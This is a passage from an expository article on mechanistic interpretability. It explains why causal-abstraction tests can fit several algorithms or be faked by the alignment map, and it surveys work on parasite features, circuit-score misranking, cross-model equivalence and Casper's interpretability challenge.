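|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To describe this network with logic gates, an analyst has to choose a cutoff above which a neuron counts as "on". Three cutoffs give three different accounts, and each is right about all four inputs:

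- With a cutoff of 2.5, h₁ detects "only a" and h₂ detects "only b". The output is true if either neuron is on.
- With a cutoff of 1.5, h₁ is a copy of a and h₂ is a copy of b. The output is true if they differ.
- With a cutoff of 0.5, h₁ switches off for "only b" and h₂ switches off for "only a". The output is true if either neuron is off.

Interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one input's run into another's, rule out all three accounts. If the input is 0, 0 and h₁ is set to its value from the run on 1, 1, the output is 1/3, which is closer to false. Under the account in which h₁ copies a, the output should be true. Similar swaps rule out the other two.

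Interventions don't always narrow the choice this well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which is small enough to search almost exhaustively. It tested every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates. It also started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that passed every interchange test. Both algorithms passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

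As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either.

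These counts probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs, even with added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training one network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations for each, up to about four functions. The test also deleted everything outside each sub-network, so some of the 85 may work alone even though the full network doesn't rely on them. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that did those layers' job perfectly.

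Some researchers would accept several explanations if all of them predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Physicists already accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. This is reasonable as long as the explanations give the same predictions on the inputs that matter. But imperfect versions of the running top-two scan and the tournament fail on different lists, so anyone who wants to predict the network's failures has to know which algorithm it uses.

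### When the map does the work

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so analysts use an alignment map to find it. The map converts a layer's values into new coordinates and gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates. The analyst swaps a variable's value there and converts the result back. Causal abstraction itself does not limit how complicated the map can be.

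Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs leave the network in the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
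- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network finds the second-largest number with the scan, but an analyst is testing whether it uses a tournament. If every list produces a distinct state, a complicated enough map can identify the list from the state and compute the first-round winners. When the analyst swaps one of the winners, the map can compute the answer that the tournament would now give and select a state that makes the network output it. The network then passes every interchange test, even though only the map computes the tournament.

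The second assumption excludes some of the networks that interest us. ARC's hand-built network for two numbers ends in the same state after reading 1, 2 as after reading 2, 3, because it keeps only the difference. Even an unrestricted map can't recover information that a network has discarded. Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption almost surely holds for transformers at the start of training, if the arithmetic is exact.

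Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, then predicts the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers replaced the usual linear map with a small neural network that can be run backwards. With this map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all. On the equality task with two pairs of items, a random network reached more than 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

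A perfect score on a random network has to come from the map, and a further test confirmed this. The learned maps worked on new sentences, but interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data.

### What justifies a simpler map

The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to linear functions. A linear map can only add and scale the network's values, so it is much less able to carry out the algorithm by itself. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. They found this suggestive but could not draw from it a principled reason to choose linear maps.

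Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this difficulty to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if we may label the states of a physical object however we like, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that an unrestricted map establishes a match in a minimal sense, since it lets the analyst control the network. But they argue that most such matches explain very little, because we usually want to know what a network will do in untested cases.

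This gives a reason to prefer some maps over others. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we think she first judges whether each pair matches. We would then expect her to handle pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. A map that works only for the pictures in the original test gives no basis for that prediction. Linear maps have done fairly well at supporting predictions about new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

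On this view, linearity is a working assumption, and it can also hide an algorithm that the network uses. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's length. A linear map can't separate the two, so an analyst who allowed only linear maps might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track positions.

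### Linear maps can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also create a false match. The false match requires two unrelated directions in the network's internal values. Inputs with and without some property differ along one direction, and moving the internal state along the other changes the output. The map combines the two directions into what looks like a single variable.

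The main example is the carry in two-digit addition. In the method taught in school, 27 + 64 produces a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If the network has a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

A simplified version shows how a network without such a variable can pass. Let c be 1 for sums with a carry and 0 for the others, and suppose that nothing later in the network uses c. Let t be a separate value that adds 10·t to the answer and is normally 0. The analyst's map replaces these with the coordinates

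u = c and v = t − c,

and treats u as the carry variable. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and t is 0, so u = 1 and v = −1. The analyst copies u = 0 from 18 + 11 and leaves v alone. Converting back gives t = u + v = −1, and the answer drops by 10 to 81. Copying a carry into a sum without one raises the answer by 10, and swaps between sums of the same kind change nothing. The test is perfect on every pair, even though the network never uses c to set t.

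Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations alone could not align the model with the carry, but a slightly more flexible map did so with high accuracy. This map rotates the whole state, then applies a linear function to only two of the new coordinates. When the researchers moved states within those two dimensions, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, and the answer shifted by ten along a perpendicular direction. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add.

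They also tested a rule that no model trained on English should have learned, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". The same kind of map made the subject's gender appear to control the verb. For the real rule, in which the subject's number controls the verb, the direction that separated the sentences and the direction that changed the verb were largely the same. Two useful checks after a successful interchange test are therefore comparing these directions and removing the variable to see whether the network still works.

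### When the score prefers the worse circuit

An analyst who starts from the network has to choose a circuit before describing its algorithm, and a poor choice can make the wrong algorithm look right. Geng and colleagues describe a recovery gap, in which a search can find the better of two equally large circuits but the score used to judge them can still lead an analyst to reject it.

Their main score compares the probabilities p(y) that the intact model gives to each output y with the probabilities q(y) that the circuit gives when it receives replacement signals:

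F = −(average over inputs of Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y))).

A perfect match scores 0 and anything else is negative. Q is a separate measure. For most tasks, it is the share of answers on new inputs that agree with the intact model's, including its mistakes. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

They applied this to circuits from four automatic search methods, on four tasks that people had already analysed in language models. Besides ACDC, the methods were EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked for each choice of replacement signals.

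| Search method | Signals from other inputs | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misranked circuits in the first column were worse by only about one or two percentage points on average, or one or two of the 100 test inputs. Two other common scores had similar error rates. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, but it was worse by at least five points in only 144 of those.

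The larger errors mostly came from using zeros. Geng and colleagues also made altered circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for others. On one task with a known algorithm, using zeros made the altered circuit score better than the original in about 72% of comparisons, with an average drop of 61 points.

In 60 of the 100 selected cases, restoring the original signals to about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough for the repairs described earlier. These were often the inputs to a single component. A circuit may therefore depend heavily on a few outside signals, which an analyst should either include in the explanation or describe as conditions for it.

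### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an explanation, without choosing one. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample them by altering parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task.

In each round, the method uses the linear comparison described earlier to check whether network A's internal values are closer to those of a variant of A than to those of network B, then makes the same check for B. If s is the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant, over n rounds, the score is

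1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 checks. If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, s is 20 and the score is 0. If the variants are no closer, s should be about 10 and the score about 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on the sorting and counting programs, then on language models that predict the recipient's name. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this pattern holds more widely, an analyst could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that scores as equivalent.

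A middling score is hard to interpret, however. Comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next word in general with how it identifies parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, which is higher than the average among the four sorting programs. The method also relies on knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, so mistakes in the search for a circuit can affect its results. Two networks could also share an algorithm that nobody has recognised.

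### No algorithm, or one not yet recognised?

In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper published two small networks and challenged readers to work out the program that had labelled each network's training data. The second network was a transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output true or false. Its possible inputs form a 113-by-113 grid, which the labelling program divided into regions with a few curves and lines.

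In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn wrote that they understood how the network labels points but could not recover the program, which they argued the network had never learned. Casper accepted the solution with a caveat. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he described the network as interpolating, or labelling each point according to nearby ones, without a coherent algorithm of its own.

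Another analyst later disagreed, arguing that the network identifies the row and applies a pattern to it. A row can be all true, all false, or switch once or twice at certain columns. Some neurons push a whole row towards true, and others push its left or right end towards true or false. With all but four of its 1,024 neurons set to zero, the network gave the same answer as the full network on 98.7% of points.

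That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because large areas of the grid have a single label. The network still gave its usual answer on 92.9% of points with all its attention replaced by an average. The analyst also built a transformer by hand that uses a similar method and labels every point correctly, which proves that the method works but not that the trained network uses it.

The errors fit both accounts. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single label and tended to make the most in rows where the label switches twice. The analyst could recover the row number from the network's internal values every time but the column only 78% of the time, so the network may have learned the pattern but misplaced the switch. Interpolation would also produce errors near the boundaries, because the nearest training points there have mixed labels. Neither account explains very well why the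 mistakes cluster at the curved boundaries, a gap that one reader of the later analysis noted.

A table of all the labels takes 113 × 113 = 12,769 bits. A list of row patterns takes at most about 16 bits per row to specify one of six patterns and up to two switching columns, or roughly 1,800 bits in total. The original program is only a few inequalities. The row method does simplify the table, but it would fit any grid whose rows switch at most twice, so it contains little of the program's logic. The analyst later suggested that the network might use the row patterns and find the switching points by interpolation, in which case each side was partly right.

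A failed search for an algorithm is poor evidence that none exists, since it rules out only the candidates tried. The claim that the network interpolates therefore needs its own tests. One is to retrain the network on a different half of the grid. If it interpolates, its errors should move, because its output depends on which neighbouring points it has seen. Another test is to leave a block of points across a curved boundary out of the training data. A network that has learned the curve should continue it through the gap, while one that interpolates should join the edges in some simpler way.

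Some tasks make the distinction much easier. In parity, changing any one bit reverses the answer, so copying the label of a training string that differs by one bit is always wrong. A network that is reliably right on new strings must be doing something systematic, even if nobody recognises it yet. The grid is nearly the opposite, because most points share their neighbours' labels and interpolation works well.

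### Safeguards against a false match

Stating rival hypotheses before testing helps analysts avoid crediting one algorithm with a test that its rivals would also have passed. Anyone who had tried only one of the two XOR algorithms would have seen a perfect result and probably stopped. One of the rivals should be that the alignment map, rather than the network's own computation, produces the high score. To test it, the analyst fixes the permitted kind of map in advance and fits the same kind to a network with random weights. If that network also scores high, the test can't support the algorithm.

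**The analyst can intervene on inputs unlike the training data.** A description or map may fit only the examples used to find it, as the maps that failed on new names did. For a network that sorts, these inputs might be lists with unusually large gaps. The network may give wrong answers on them, so the analyst should check whether the proposed account of how the network carries out the algorithm predicts those wrong answers too.

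**Repeating the work with different random seeds** helps an analyst avoid mistaking an accident of one network for the way networks solve a task. Ten networks that all use the same method are good evidence, but if a quarter of all networks used another method, a sample of ten would still miss it about 6% of the time. Repeating the search for a match within one network is also useful, because several equally good matches in different places show that the location isn't identifiable. Replication doesn't catch a flaw in the test itself. For example, the false link between gender and verbs in *Parasite Features* also appeared in other language models.

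A description can cover the easy inputs and leave out an important part of the mechanism. The four neurons in Casper's transformer disagree with the full network on about 170 of the 12,769 points. If most of these points lie along the curved boundaries, they are the ones that matter most for distinguishing the row method from interpolation. An analyst should say where a description fails and whether it predicts the network's own mistakes. Surprise accounting and short proofs of accuracy quantify what is missing, though so far only for very small networks.
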